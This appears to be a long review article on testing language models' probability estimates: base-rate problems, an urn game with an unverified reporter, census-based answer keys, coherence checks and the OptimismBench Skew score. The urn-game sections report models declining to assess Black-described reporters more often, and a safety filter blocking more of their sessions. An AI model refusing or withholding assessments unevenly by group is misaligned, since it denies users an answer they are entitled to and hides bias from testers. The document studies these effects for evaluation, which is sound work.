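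Beucler and colleagues developed such a measure for simpler problems that describe a person with a single adjective, such as "kind" or "loud". They asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to rate from 0 to 100 how well an adjective fits a typical member of a group, and averaged 20 ratings for each combination. The strength of the stereotype is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' averages. If "nerdy" scored 80 for computer programmers and 10 for construction workers, the strength would be ln 8, or 2.08. A strength of zero means the adjective fits both groups equally well.

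GPT-4's average ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of 50 people from the United States and Canada across 100 combinations of adjective and group. In a second experiment, 151 people each answered 240 problems in which the sizes of the two groups ranged from 50 and 950 to 950 and 50. Each one-unit increase in stereotype strength multiplied the odds of choosing the matching group by about 3.5.

Beucler and colleagues then examined 88 problems that earlier researchers had written to trigger strong stereotypes. The strength of the stereotypes ranged from 0.02, for whether a "helpful" person was a consultant or an aerobics instructor, to 2.17, for whether a "loud" person was a high school coach or a librarian.

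This variation greatly affects how a tester should judge copying. If we treat the strengths as true log likelihood ratios and give the favoured group a 30% share, the correct answer is about 30% for the weakest problem and 79% for the strongest. A model that copied the 30% share both times would be about right on the first and 49 points too low on the second. Averaging over both problems would hide this difference.

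These figures are rough because a typicality rating isn't a frequency. A rating of 80 for "nerdy" programmers doesn't mean that 80% of programmers are nerdy, and the ratings came from a prompt specifically about common stereotypes rather than facts. The measure is therefore better for ranking problems than for calculating exact answers. If a model's answers don't change as the stereotype gets stronger, it is probably copying the stated group share. A tester can choose weak, medium and strong problems from the 109,098 already published with their strengths, instead of writing new ones.

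### Does the model recognise Jack?

The description of Jack has appeared in psychology papers since 1973, so a model may have learned from its training text that the right answer depends on the base rate. It could then give a sensible-looking answer without working out the probability.

Bini and colleagues used the original description of Jack. They put both versions in one prompt, told the models to treat them as separate, and collected 100 responses from each model. They classified responses as rational, human-like or neither. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational responses every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, and 10% of its responses were human-like. We can't tell from the label "rational" alone whether a model used the description, since answers of 30% and 70% fit Bayes' rule as well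 as 63% and 90% do.

Li and Rui's study also tested the three successful models, but with a person called Jason and different professions. For the description of a typical computer scientist, the correct ratio was 9, but the models' ratios were 1.2 for GPT-4, 2.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 for Llama 3 70B. This is what we would expect if the models had recognised Jack but not Jason. But among other differences between the studies, both versions of Jack's problem were in one prompt, which makes the change in the number of engineers obvious.

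The format also seems to matter in another famous problem from Kahneman and Tversky. Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and respondents often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Bini and colleagues put the two options side by side, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B always answered correctly. In Zhang and Ma's study, where each digital twin judged only one option, all six models rated the feminist bank teller as more likely on average. The models and instructions were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that models can make the error even on a famous problem when they don't see both options together.

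Knowing the statistical rule may not be enough either. In *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) collected 49 published problems about resemblance and chance, and wrote 153 new ones that tested for the same mistakes in different situations. The four models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, applied the rules correctly on purely statistical questions. On the story problems, GPT-4 answered only 31% correctly without special prompting. A hint to use its existing knowledge improved its performance.

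To test for recognition, a tester can give the same model the original problem and a reworded one in the same format. The new problem might concern 37 beekeepers and 63 accountants, with a description about as informative as Jack's. Swapping the two group sizes should change the odds by a factor of (63/37)², or about 2.9. If the model passes this check with Jack but fails it with the beekeepers, its success with Jack probably depends on familiar wording.

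A model that copies the stated share in both problems will pass both checks, so the tester also needs a version in which the remembered answer is wrong. For example, the question could keep Jack's description and the 30 engineers but add that he designs bridges for a living. The right answer is then close to 100%, and a model that still answers 30% has not accounted for his job.

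## Two urns and an unverified report: when one number is missing

Jack's description has no known likelihood ratio, so a tester can't say exactly how far a model's answer is from the right one. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game of coloured chips. The researchers know every number in the game and tell the model all but one.

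The model has to judge which of two urns the chips come from. The prompt gives the mixture of colours in each urn and the prior probability of each urn. The model sees one chip. Another participant then looks at a second chip in private and reports its colour, adding that they aren't sure how informative it is. The prompt doesn't mention that the reports are true 80% of the time, so the model has to estimate the reporter's reliability, meaning the probability that the report is true. It states this estimate along with its final probability for the urns.

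### What the report is worth

Suppose urn A contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, urn B has the opposite mixture, and the two urns are equally likely. The first chip is red, which raises the probability of urn A from 50% to 70%. The participant then reports a second red chip.

If the reporter's reliability is 0.8, a report of "red" can arise from urn A in two ways: a truthful report of a red chip (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or a false report of a blue one (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The total is 0.62 for urn A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for urn B. The likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, which raises the odds of urn A from 2.33 to 3.81, a probability of about 79%.

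| Reliability the model assumes | Urn A after a report of red | Urn A after a report of blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 (the true figure) | 79% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 50% |

A reliability of 0.5 makes the report worthless, so the answer stays at 70% whichever colour the participant names. That is 9 points too low after a report of red and 11 points too high after a report of blue. Over many such games the signed errors average to zero, because after a red first chip, reports of red are a little more common than reports of blue. A model that ignored every report would still be perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be only slightly worse, at 0.210 instead of 0.200. A tester has to look at the stated reliability itself to find out whether a model is ignoring the reports.

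It is reasonable to discount an unverified report somewhat, and most models do. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same new information either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 configurations, the hearsay wording moved the stated probabilities 2 to 9 points less. The right discount is unknown because those questions had no correct answer, whereas in the urn game it follows from the 80%.

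### Answers of exactly one half

Arnold and colleagues varied only how the prompt described the reporter. One of the 22 versions gave no description. Others mentioned a trivial trait, such as being tall or left-handed, or used a single word for race or nationality, as in "a French participant". Eight combined race, sex and occupation, as in "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl".

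The researchers tested six models, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. This made ten configurations and, with 30 sessions for each description, 6,600 sessions in total. The researchers drew the urns, chips and reports independently of the descriptions, so the evidence gave no reason to rate one group's reliability above another's.

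Many of the stated reliabilities were exactly 0.5, and almost all the others were above 0.6. At most 1.4% fell between those values in any configuration. Arnold and colleagues count 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter, because if it were the lowest degree of trust, we would expect some answers of 0.55.

People use 50% in a similar way. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) attributes the surplus of 50s in surveys to people saying "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate. Respondents were more likely to say they didn't know the chances after answering 50% than after giving another number. A tester might therefore leave out answers of 50%, as OptimismBench does,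 but in the urn game they are the main result.

The prompt might have encouraged answers of 0.5, because it defined 0.5 as "no information". Naming an option can make models choose it much more often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, added a line to a quiz prompt telling small open models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstentions rose from 20% to 91%. When Arnold and colleagues removed their definition of 0.5, models declined less often, but 11.7% of answers were still exactly 0.5 and none fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The racial difference also remained, at 27% for reporters described as Black and 3% for those described as white.

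An answer of 0.5 would be right for someone who thought a false report as likely as a true one. The models' most common justification was that they had no track record for the reporter. But they had no track record for any of the reporters, so this can't justify declining some groups more often than others. It didn't lead to a consistent number either. For a white participant, Claude Opus 5 also noted the lack of a track record, but it found no reason to discount their word and gave a reliability of 0.9.

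### Large differences between models

The table compares reporters described as Black with those described as white. Each group had 150 sessions in each configuration. Luna is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and Terra is the larger gpt-5.6-terra.

| Configuration | Exactly 0.5, Black-described | Exactly 0.5, white-described | Average otherwise, Black-described | Average otherwise, white-described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
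| Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
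| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Luna at high effort had the widest gap, but when it did assess reporters, it gave those described as Black slightly more credit. Terra declined to assess reporters described as white more often, and when it didn't decline, it almost always treated the report as certainly true. Opus never declined but overestimated everyone's reliability. Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference across the eight combined descriptions, although Haiku declined to assess "a Black participant" more often than "a white participant" (90% against 70%).

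Arnold and colleagues think that post-training teaches models not to use protected attributes, and that models comply by not assessing the person at all. They call this "invisibilization". The explanation has some support from Luna, which mentioned race in 65% of its justifications for declining a "Black" reporter. However, Terra's results count against it, and even trivial traits such as left-handedness made models decline more often than no description did. The study also didn't test any model before post-training, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

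Claude Fable 5.1, run only at low effort, is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions before the model produced an answer. The filter blocked 66% of sessions in which the reporter was described as Black and 41% of those in which the reporter was described as white. A tester who analysed only the completed answers would miss this difference.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found the same problem in tests for biased language. In one of their two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many bias tests discard refusals. Scoring them like other answers didn't help, because most of the scoring tools that could tell responses apart rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which tended to make the model look fairer to North Koreans. The researchers recommend reporting each group's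 refusal rate next to the scores for completed answers.

### How an average hides two opposite effects

A model's average stated reliability combines sessions in which it declined to assess the reporter, answering 0.5, with sessions in which it gave an assessment. For Luna at high effort, the average is 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.85, or 0.69, for Black-described reporters and 0.78 for white-described reporters. The difference of 0.09 looks modest because Luna declined more often for Black-described reporters but rated them higher when it did assess them, which partly offsets the effect of declining. If a tester removed the answers of 0.5, the remaining averages of 0.85 and 0.81 would suggest a small bias in favour of Black-described reporters.

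For male professors, the two effects cancelled out. Luna at high effort declined to assess the Black professor in 27% of sessions and the white professor in 10%, but both had an average reliability of 0.77. This implies that when Luna assessed them, it rated the Black professor at about 0.87 and the white professor at about 0.80.

An average can also be accurate when almost none of the individual answers are. At low effort, Terra's answers averaged about 0.80 over all descriptions, which matches the true reliability, but it answered 0.5 in 39% of sessions and 1.0 in 59%.

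### Is the arithmetic at fault?

The final probabilities could differ between groups because the models assumed different reliabilities or because they combined the numbers incorrectly. Arnold and colleagues could check this because they knew the urns, the prior and the chips in every session. They compared each model's probability after the first chip with the exact answer, and its final probability with the answer implied by the reliability it had stated.

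In nine of the ten configurations, the median error was below 0.0001 in log-odds after the first chip and below 0.001 at the end. Around a probability of 79%, an error of 0.001 is less than a fiftieth of a percentage point. At most 5% of sessions had a final error above 0.25, or about four points. Haiku, the tenth configuration, had a median error of 0.17 after the first chip, which is between three and four points at 70%, and its final error exceeded 0.25 in 20% of sessions.

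Except in Haiku's case, the differences between groups came almost entirely from the number the prompt left out. Luna's arithmetic was just as good when it ignored the reporter. If the prompt had stated the 80%, the same models would probably have given nearly the same answer for every reporter.

The separation may be this clean only because models in the game must give the reliability as a number, and there is an exact formula for using it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) told 13 mostly older models that a named news site had given a certain answer to a numerical question, then measured how far the models' own answers moved. In one version, the models first rated the site's reliability. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of published ratings, and the size of the movement correlated at only 0.46 with the models'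 own ratings. These models misjudged the sources and applied their own judgements inconsistently.

Even when a source's reliability is stated, a model may not use it if nobody asks for a calculation. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. A hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and one that is never right should count against the answer it names. Both models still moved towards the hinted answer in both cases.

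### Why warnings made matters worse

An obvious remedy, warning the model that the reporter can be wrong, widened the gap in how often Luna declined Black-described and white-described reporters. Arnold and colleagues added the sentence "Their reports are not always accurate" for Luna at low effort, which is true of a reporter who is right 80% of the time. The warning mostly made Luna switch from an assessment to 0.5. Luna declined 72% of Black-described reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white-described ones, up from 13%, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 points. When Luna did assess reporters, its average fell only from 0.83 to 0.77.

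The researchers also told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and to assess the reporter as it would any participant. It then declined 63% to 93% of the time for every group, including reporters with no description. Perhaps the instruction drew attention to how little the model knew about any participant.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Luna declined about 30% of the time overall at both low and high reasoning effort, but the racial gap across the eight combined descriptions widened from 21 points at low effort to 39 at high effort.

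### Scoring against revealed truth

Arnold and colleagues then extended the game to up to twelve rounds with the same reporter and treated the stated reliability as a forecast that the report was true. Each round's score was 1 minus the forecast's Brier score, so higher was better. If reports are true 80% of the time, always answering 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, always answering 1.0 averages 0.80, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.75 every round.

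When the models were told about the score but never whether a report was true, Luna at low effort declined in 97% to 100% of first rounds and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Its average without scoring had been 0.81. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, while Opus didn't change and Haiku declined less often. Fable's filter refused none of its 120 scored sessions, so just mentioning a score can also change refusals.

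The results improved when the program also revealed the reporter's chip after each round. Luna still declined most reporters at first, but its average reliability estimate then rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Its answers followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a rate as (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). This gives 0.5 with no record and 10/13, or 0.77, after nine true reports out of eleven.

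Luna's estimates for Black-described and white-described reporters with identical records rose together. Opus initially put too much trust in the reporters, at 0.90 for Black-described and 0.82 for white-described ones, and then lowered its estimates. In the paper's results section, the racial difference was below 0.02 in all five configurations by the last four rounds, but the abstract gives four of five.

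Arnold and colleagues didn't test revealing the truth without a score, so their experiment can't show whether the score was necessary. A record alone can be enough for some judgements. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models a 20-week log in which one villager had forecast the river level correctly 18 times and another 10 times. Without any scoring, every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's new forecasts, by 15 to 41 points. Despite this record, when the better forecaster said that a river spirit had helped, models gave less credence to that person's explanations of other events, even those with natural causes.

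Feedback may also help less when it comes from different questions. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), four models played 50 rounds of a quiz that scored their confidence, then answered new questions with the record of those rounds in the prompt. The record alone reduced their average calibration error only from 0.311 to 0.279.

A user who asks about a single report usually has no record to supply. In the first round of the scored game with revealed truth, Luna, Terra and Sonnet treated the groups alike mainly because they declined 80% to 100% of reporters.

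## Population rates the model must recall for itself

The reporter's 80% reliability existed only inside the urn game, so no model could have learned it in advance. But most base rates that people ask about describe real populations. Government surveys report what share of adults have diabetes or earn more than $50,000, for example, and many of these figures appear in the text that models learn from. A tester can therefore leave the rate out of the question and check the model's answer against the official figure.

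### Official statistics as an answer key

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used the American Community Survey, which holds answers from about 3.2 million people. Their software, folktexts, turns one person's answers into a short description and prompts a model to say whether that person's income was above or below $50,000. People who fit the same description have different incomes, so the best answer is a probability equal to the share of them who earn more than $50,000. The tester can compare a model's answers about many people with the incomes those people reported.

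The researchers tested 17 models in two ways. When they asked a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", post-trained models were too sure of one answer, while models without post-training weren't sure enough. When they asked for the probability as a number, the post-trained models were much better calibrated, though slightly worse at telling high earners from low earners. These models are several generations old, but the comparison is a reason not to judge a model's stated rates by its token probabilities.

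A model could be well calibrated just by giving the national share above $50,000 as the probability for every person, so Cruz and colleagues also measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a person above $50,000 than to a person below it. A model that repeated the national share would do no better than chance on that measure.

The national share is a poor test of estimation because a model may have memorised it. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by filtering public datasets at random to produce quantities such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Nobody is likely to have published that figure, but a well-informed person could make a sensible guess. The test has 178 quantities from a health survey, company finances and job listings, and most of them are averages rather than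 base rates. For each quantity, the model gave a distribution of likely values, and the researchers compared the distribution's mean with an estimate from five randomly chosen records.

Five records give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from five people using Laplace's rule is off by about 12 percentage points on average. Even so, most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, had average errors at least as large as those of the five-record estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the true value than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health quantities, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those from job listings. It was closer than the 30-record estimate for 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively.

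### Missing knowledge, the wrong group or reluctance

A model may give a wrong rate because it never learned the figure. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4 for populations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. All three gave the county's exact 2020 population every time. But when asked about census tracts, which are small areas within the county, each model matched the Census Bureau's count in at most 3 of roughly 890 answers. The models could recall the well-known county figure but had to estimate the tract figures, so a correct national rate is little evidence that a model's rates for smaller groups are also correct.

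The model may also give an accurate rate for the wrong population. The share of people earning more than $50,000 depends on the country and the year, so the folktexts prompt states that the respondent took part in a 2018 survey of US residents. If a tester leaves this out, they can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from a poor estimate of the rate or from a different choice of population.

The name of a group can also skew a model's estimate, even when the group itself is clear. The Census Bureau divides tracts into block groups, but some tracts contain only one, so the tract and the block group are the same place. Shah and colleagues asked about 60 of these places under both names, giving the same centre point and land area each time. The models gave lower answers for "block group", by a median of 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27% for GPT-6 Luna and 29% for GPT-5.4. The places had a median of 1,526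 people, but the first two models' median answers were 1,228 and 1,220, almost exactly the county's typical block group size (1,218). Those two models seem to have estimated the population of a typical block group instead of the one described.

A model may also be reluctant to give a figure. Shah and colleagues told their models to give a best estimate and not refuse, and they counted refusals as missing answers. Reluctance is harder to spot when the model does give a number, as with the answers of exactly 0.5 in the urn game. If a model answers 50% to avoid giving an estimate, the answer looks like an ordinary error when the tester compares it with an official rate.

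### Checking a rate against its parts

When no official figure exists, the tester can still check whether a model's rates agree with each other. Suppose that 75% of a country's adults are under 65 and 25% are 65 or over. If 20% of the younger group and 60% of the older group take medication for high blood pressure, the rate for all adults has to be

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 15% + 15% = 30%

The law of total probability gives a population's rate as the sum of its groups' rates, each weighted by the group's share of the population. It holds for any way of dividing the population, as long as everyone belongs to exactly one group.

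The table shows three invented models that answer separate questions about each group and about all adults.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Weighted sum | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Model B | 35% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Model C | 10% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

Only Model A is incoherent, meaning that its answers contradict each other. Its direct answer of 42% would require 55% of adults to be 65 or over. Yet its rates for both groups are exactly right, and a user could get the correct overall rate by weighting them by population share and adding them up. Model B passes the check although all its answers are wrong. It moves each true rate halfway towards 50%, and a shift of that kind always leaves the weighted sum equal to the direct answer. Model C also passes, with the right overall rate, because its errors on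 the two groups cancel out.

The tester can weight the group rates by official population shares or by the model's own estimates of those shares. With official shares, Model A's gap might arise because its estimate of the share of adults over 65 is wrong. Using the model's own estimates removes this explanation. Whatever the weights, the overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest group rates, so a direct answer of 70% from Model A would be inconsistent with its group rates.

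Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied this check to frontier models in several subject areas. They split a population in two, then repeatedly split each part again. They described each group to the model, asked for an estimate, and combined the estimates into one for the whole population. The combined estimates often disagreed with the model's direct estimates for the whole population and with those from coarser or finer splits. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had earlier found that older models also broke the rules of probability, in some of the same ways people do.

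Wolf and colleagues also compared the estimates with human data, using persona prompting, in which a model answers as a member of a described group. As with Model A, the totals built from small groups were often closer to the human figures than the model's direct answer for the whole population. The researchers call this pattern the "macro fallacy" and conclude that models contain relevant information about groups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

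### Estimates for groups, or choices by their members?

Adding up groups can also make the result worse. Suppose 60% of every group prefers buses to trams. If the tester asks for the percentage in each group, a good model answers 60% each time and the total is right. If the tester instead asks the model to play one member of each group and choose, it may pick buses every time, so the total is 100%. GPT-4o behaved similarly when Jang and colleagues asked it to choose A 70% of the time.

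*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares asking a model for a whole population's distribution of answers in a single reply with having it play 40 characters who each choose an answer. The most popular answer got 36% on average in the direct distributions and 69% among the characters.

Newer models don't necessarily recall population rates more accurately. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models played 640 survey respondents each, and their pooled choices differed from those of real people by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. GPT-6 Sol was 31 points away, and the much older GPT-4.1-mini was 30. *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on abortion and immigration questions changed with how finely the population was divided, so a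 model that matches a survey at one level of detail may not match it at another.

### Neighbourhoods that don't add up

The Cook County study shows how large the disagreements can be. Its main part covered 300 tracts and their 964 block groups. The models answered each question three times in separate calls, and Shah and colleagues compared the average for each tract with the sum of the averages for its block groups. The answers are counts, so the block-group averages can be added without weighting.

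The median gap was 16% of the tract estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol, 18% for GPT-6 Luna and 27% for GPT-5.4. Some of this could be noise, since the models gave different answers to the same question. The researchers simulated models whose underlying estimates added up perfectly but whose answers varied just as much from run to run. In these simulations, the median gap was almost never above 6%, 8% and 11%, respectively.

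The table shows how far the sum was above or below the model's own answer for the tract. The direction of the gap depended on how many block groups the tract had.

| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

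Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to stay close to a typical size. In a smaller sample of 89 block groups, when real populations differed tenfold, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed only about fourfold. If a model gives every block group about 1,200 people, its answers add up to 2,400 for a tract with two block groups and 7,200 for a tract with six, but its answer for the whole tract doesn't grow to match.

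Guessing close to a typical value is sensible when you know little about a place. Simple statistical formulas given similar information about each area had gaps about as large as those of the best models. A gap is therefore good evidence that the model is estimating instead of recalling, but not necessarily that it reasons badly. This explanation also doesn't directly apply to percentages. Model B moved every rate towards a fixed value and remained coherent, so the inconsistencies that Wolf and colleagues found probably have some other cause as well.

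Adding up estimates for smaller areas improved the answers here too. On tracts set aside for this test, GPT-6.1 Sol's typical answer was off by a factor of 1.20. Adding up its estimates for each tract's block groups reduced that to 1.14. Asking about the whole tract twelve times and averaging the answers made almost no difference, so the improvement came from asking about smaller places, not just from collecting more answers.

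When one prompt asked about both the tract and its block groups, the block-group estimates added up almost perfectly to the tract estimate, because the models chose a total and divided it. In the main study, this made the block-group estimates less accurate for all three models. A tester who asks about the whole and the parts together will see consistent answers and may miss the problem, so asking in separate conversations is a better test.

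A model's estimates can also be coherent but wrong about a particular place. For one tract on Chicago's southwest side, GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group estimates added up to within about 4% of its estimate for the whole tract, but both figures were about 40% too low. Grok 4.7's estimate for the same tract was within 4% of the true total, although its block-group estimates added up to 24% less. Multiplying each area's size by the county's average population density gives numbers that always add up but have a median error of 62%. Still, in a smaller study of 30 tracts that tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, the less coherent combinations tended to be less accurate, so the coherence check is more useful for comparing models than for approving a single answer.

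### The same check with the evidence supplied

Models might fail these checks because they have to supply the rates themselves, or because they can't combine rates consistently. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) put the evidence in the prompt to test whether models can combine rates consistently. For example, a model read a news source's record of true and false reports and the source's report on a new claim. In separate calls, the model gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true given a careful source and given a careless one.

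GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own weighted sums by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models whose neighbourhood figures didn't add up in Cook County. The tasks and measures differ, but this suggests that its trouble there came more from missing figures than from an inability to combine them. More reasoning didn't help in either study. GPT-6.1 Sol's neighbourhood totals were no more coherent at high effort than at low effort, and in Potash's test, models that used around ten times as many reasoning tokens as the two leaders were less coherent.

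Potash also used three wordings of some questions to separate lasting contradictions from unstable answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps largely persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

The weighted sum wasn't always more accurate than the direct answer. Where Gemini's two figures disagreed most, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. The macro fallacy is therefore not a general rule, and a tester should check which method is more accurate for a given model before replacing direct answers with sums.

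### The doctor and the nurse

In Vitali and Banaji's study of a doctor and a nurse, the models had to recall a base rate before they were given any evidence. The median initial estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor and the woman the nurse was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These versions date from August 2024 and February 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

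Whether those priors are good depends on the proportion of men in both jobs. Suppose men are 60% of doctors and 10% of nurses. The chance of picking a male doctor and a female nurse is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance of a female doctor and a male nurse is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. When one is a man and the other a woman, the man is therefore the doctor in 0.54 out of 0.58 cases, or 93%. With these shares, both models' priors would be at least 20 points too low. One way to make that mistake is to use only the share of doctors who are men and ignore that most nurses are women.

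The models' later answers can't reveal such an error. If no nurses perform surgery, as the models estimated, whoever operated must be the doctor, whether the prior was 67% or 93%. A model that comes close to Bayes' rule in this case has applied a near-certain clue, but we can hardly tell whether it used its prior.

A weaker clue would test the prior properly. Suppose the woman did something ten times as common among doctors as among nurses. By Bayes' rule, a model that started with a 67% chance that the man was the doctor should now give the woman an 83% chance. A model that started with 93% should give her a 43% chance, which leaves the man more likely to be the doctor.

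Vitali and Banaji also repeated the task with a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control. The order of the questions mattered here too, since asking first how many people in each job speak to air traffic control changed the models' probabilities but not people's.

After the questions about the pilot and some unrelated trivia, the models judged a person who, after learning that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people gave median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2, and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning about the pilot.

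The accuracy ratings are less inconsistent than they look. If no nurse performs surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, so the person was wrong to think the man was more likely to be one. The models' own estimates in the doctor-nurse task lead to that conclusion. This argument is weaker for another test, where the models' answers condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People who aren't butchers sometimes carve a pig, so the share of men in the trade could affect the correct answer. But the researchers didn't ask the models for those rates, so we can't check these answers against the models' own numbers.

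A tester who wants to know why a model answered 67% can ask it in separate conversations what share of doctors and what share of nurses are men. If the answers are far from the official figures, the model doesn't know them. If the answers are about right and imply 93%, the model knows the figures but isn't using them correctly. Repeating the question with the same percentages but a less sensitive distinction, such as which of two universities the doctor and the nurse attended, would help show whether the model is avoiding a statement about gender or combining the rates incorrectly.

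## The OptimismBench experiment, with and without a stated rate

A tester can look up what share of doctors are men in official statistics, but not how likely a particular student is to pass a particular exam. OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama published in July 2026, includes questions that give a rate and questions that don't. The 16 models in the main comparison repeated the stated rates without error. When a question gave no rate, most of them assigned opposite outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100% on average.

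### The two sets of questions

The control set has 15 questions whose answers are in the text or follow from simple arithmetic. Some concern the chance that a fair die shows more than 4 (33.3%), that a playing card is a heart (25%), or that two coin tosses both land heads (25%). Others state the rate, for example that an investor backs 10% of start-ups or that a graduate school admits 25% of applicants.

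The main set has 60 scenarios with no stated rate, ten each about academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. In another, the owner of a clothing shop is thinking of selling online but has never run an online shop. The researchers wanted scenarios for which reasonable estimates could range from 20% to 80%.

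Each scenario has two questions that form a complement pair, such as whether the student will pass the exam and whether the student will not. Both questions include the same description. The model answers each question five or ten times, giving a whole number from 0 to 100 and one or two sentences of reasoning each time. It is instructed to estimate what will happen regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad.

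### From two answers to one score

The Skew of a scenario is the two percentages added together, minus 100:

Skew = stated probability of success + stated probability of failure − 100

Cho and Koshiyama write the same formula as the probability of success minus (100 − the probability of failure). The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. For the exam, GPT-5.4 once gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, eight points more than its direct answer, so the Skew is 72 + 20 − 100 = −8.

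A model's overall score is its average over all the scenarios. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, so the exam example isn't typical of it. An average of +10 means the two answers add up to 110% on average, as they would if the model gave 62% for success and 48% for failure.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew "optimistic" and a negative one "pessimistic". These labels are an interpretation, since a model that gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names would also have a positive Skew.

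### Results with and without a rate

On the control questions, all the models gave the stated values, and the average offset was 0.00. The table shows the results for the scenarios without a rate.

| Model | Developer | Average Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
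| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
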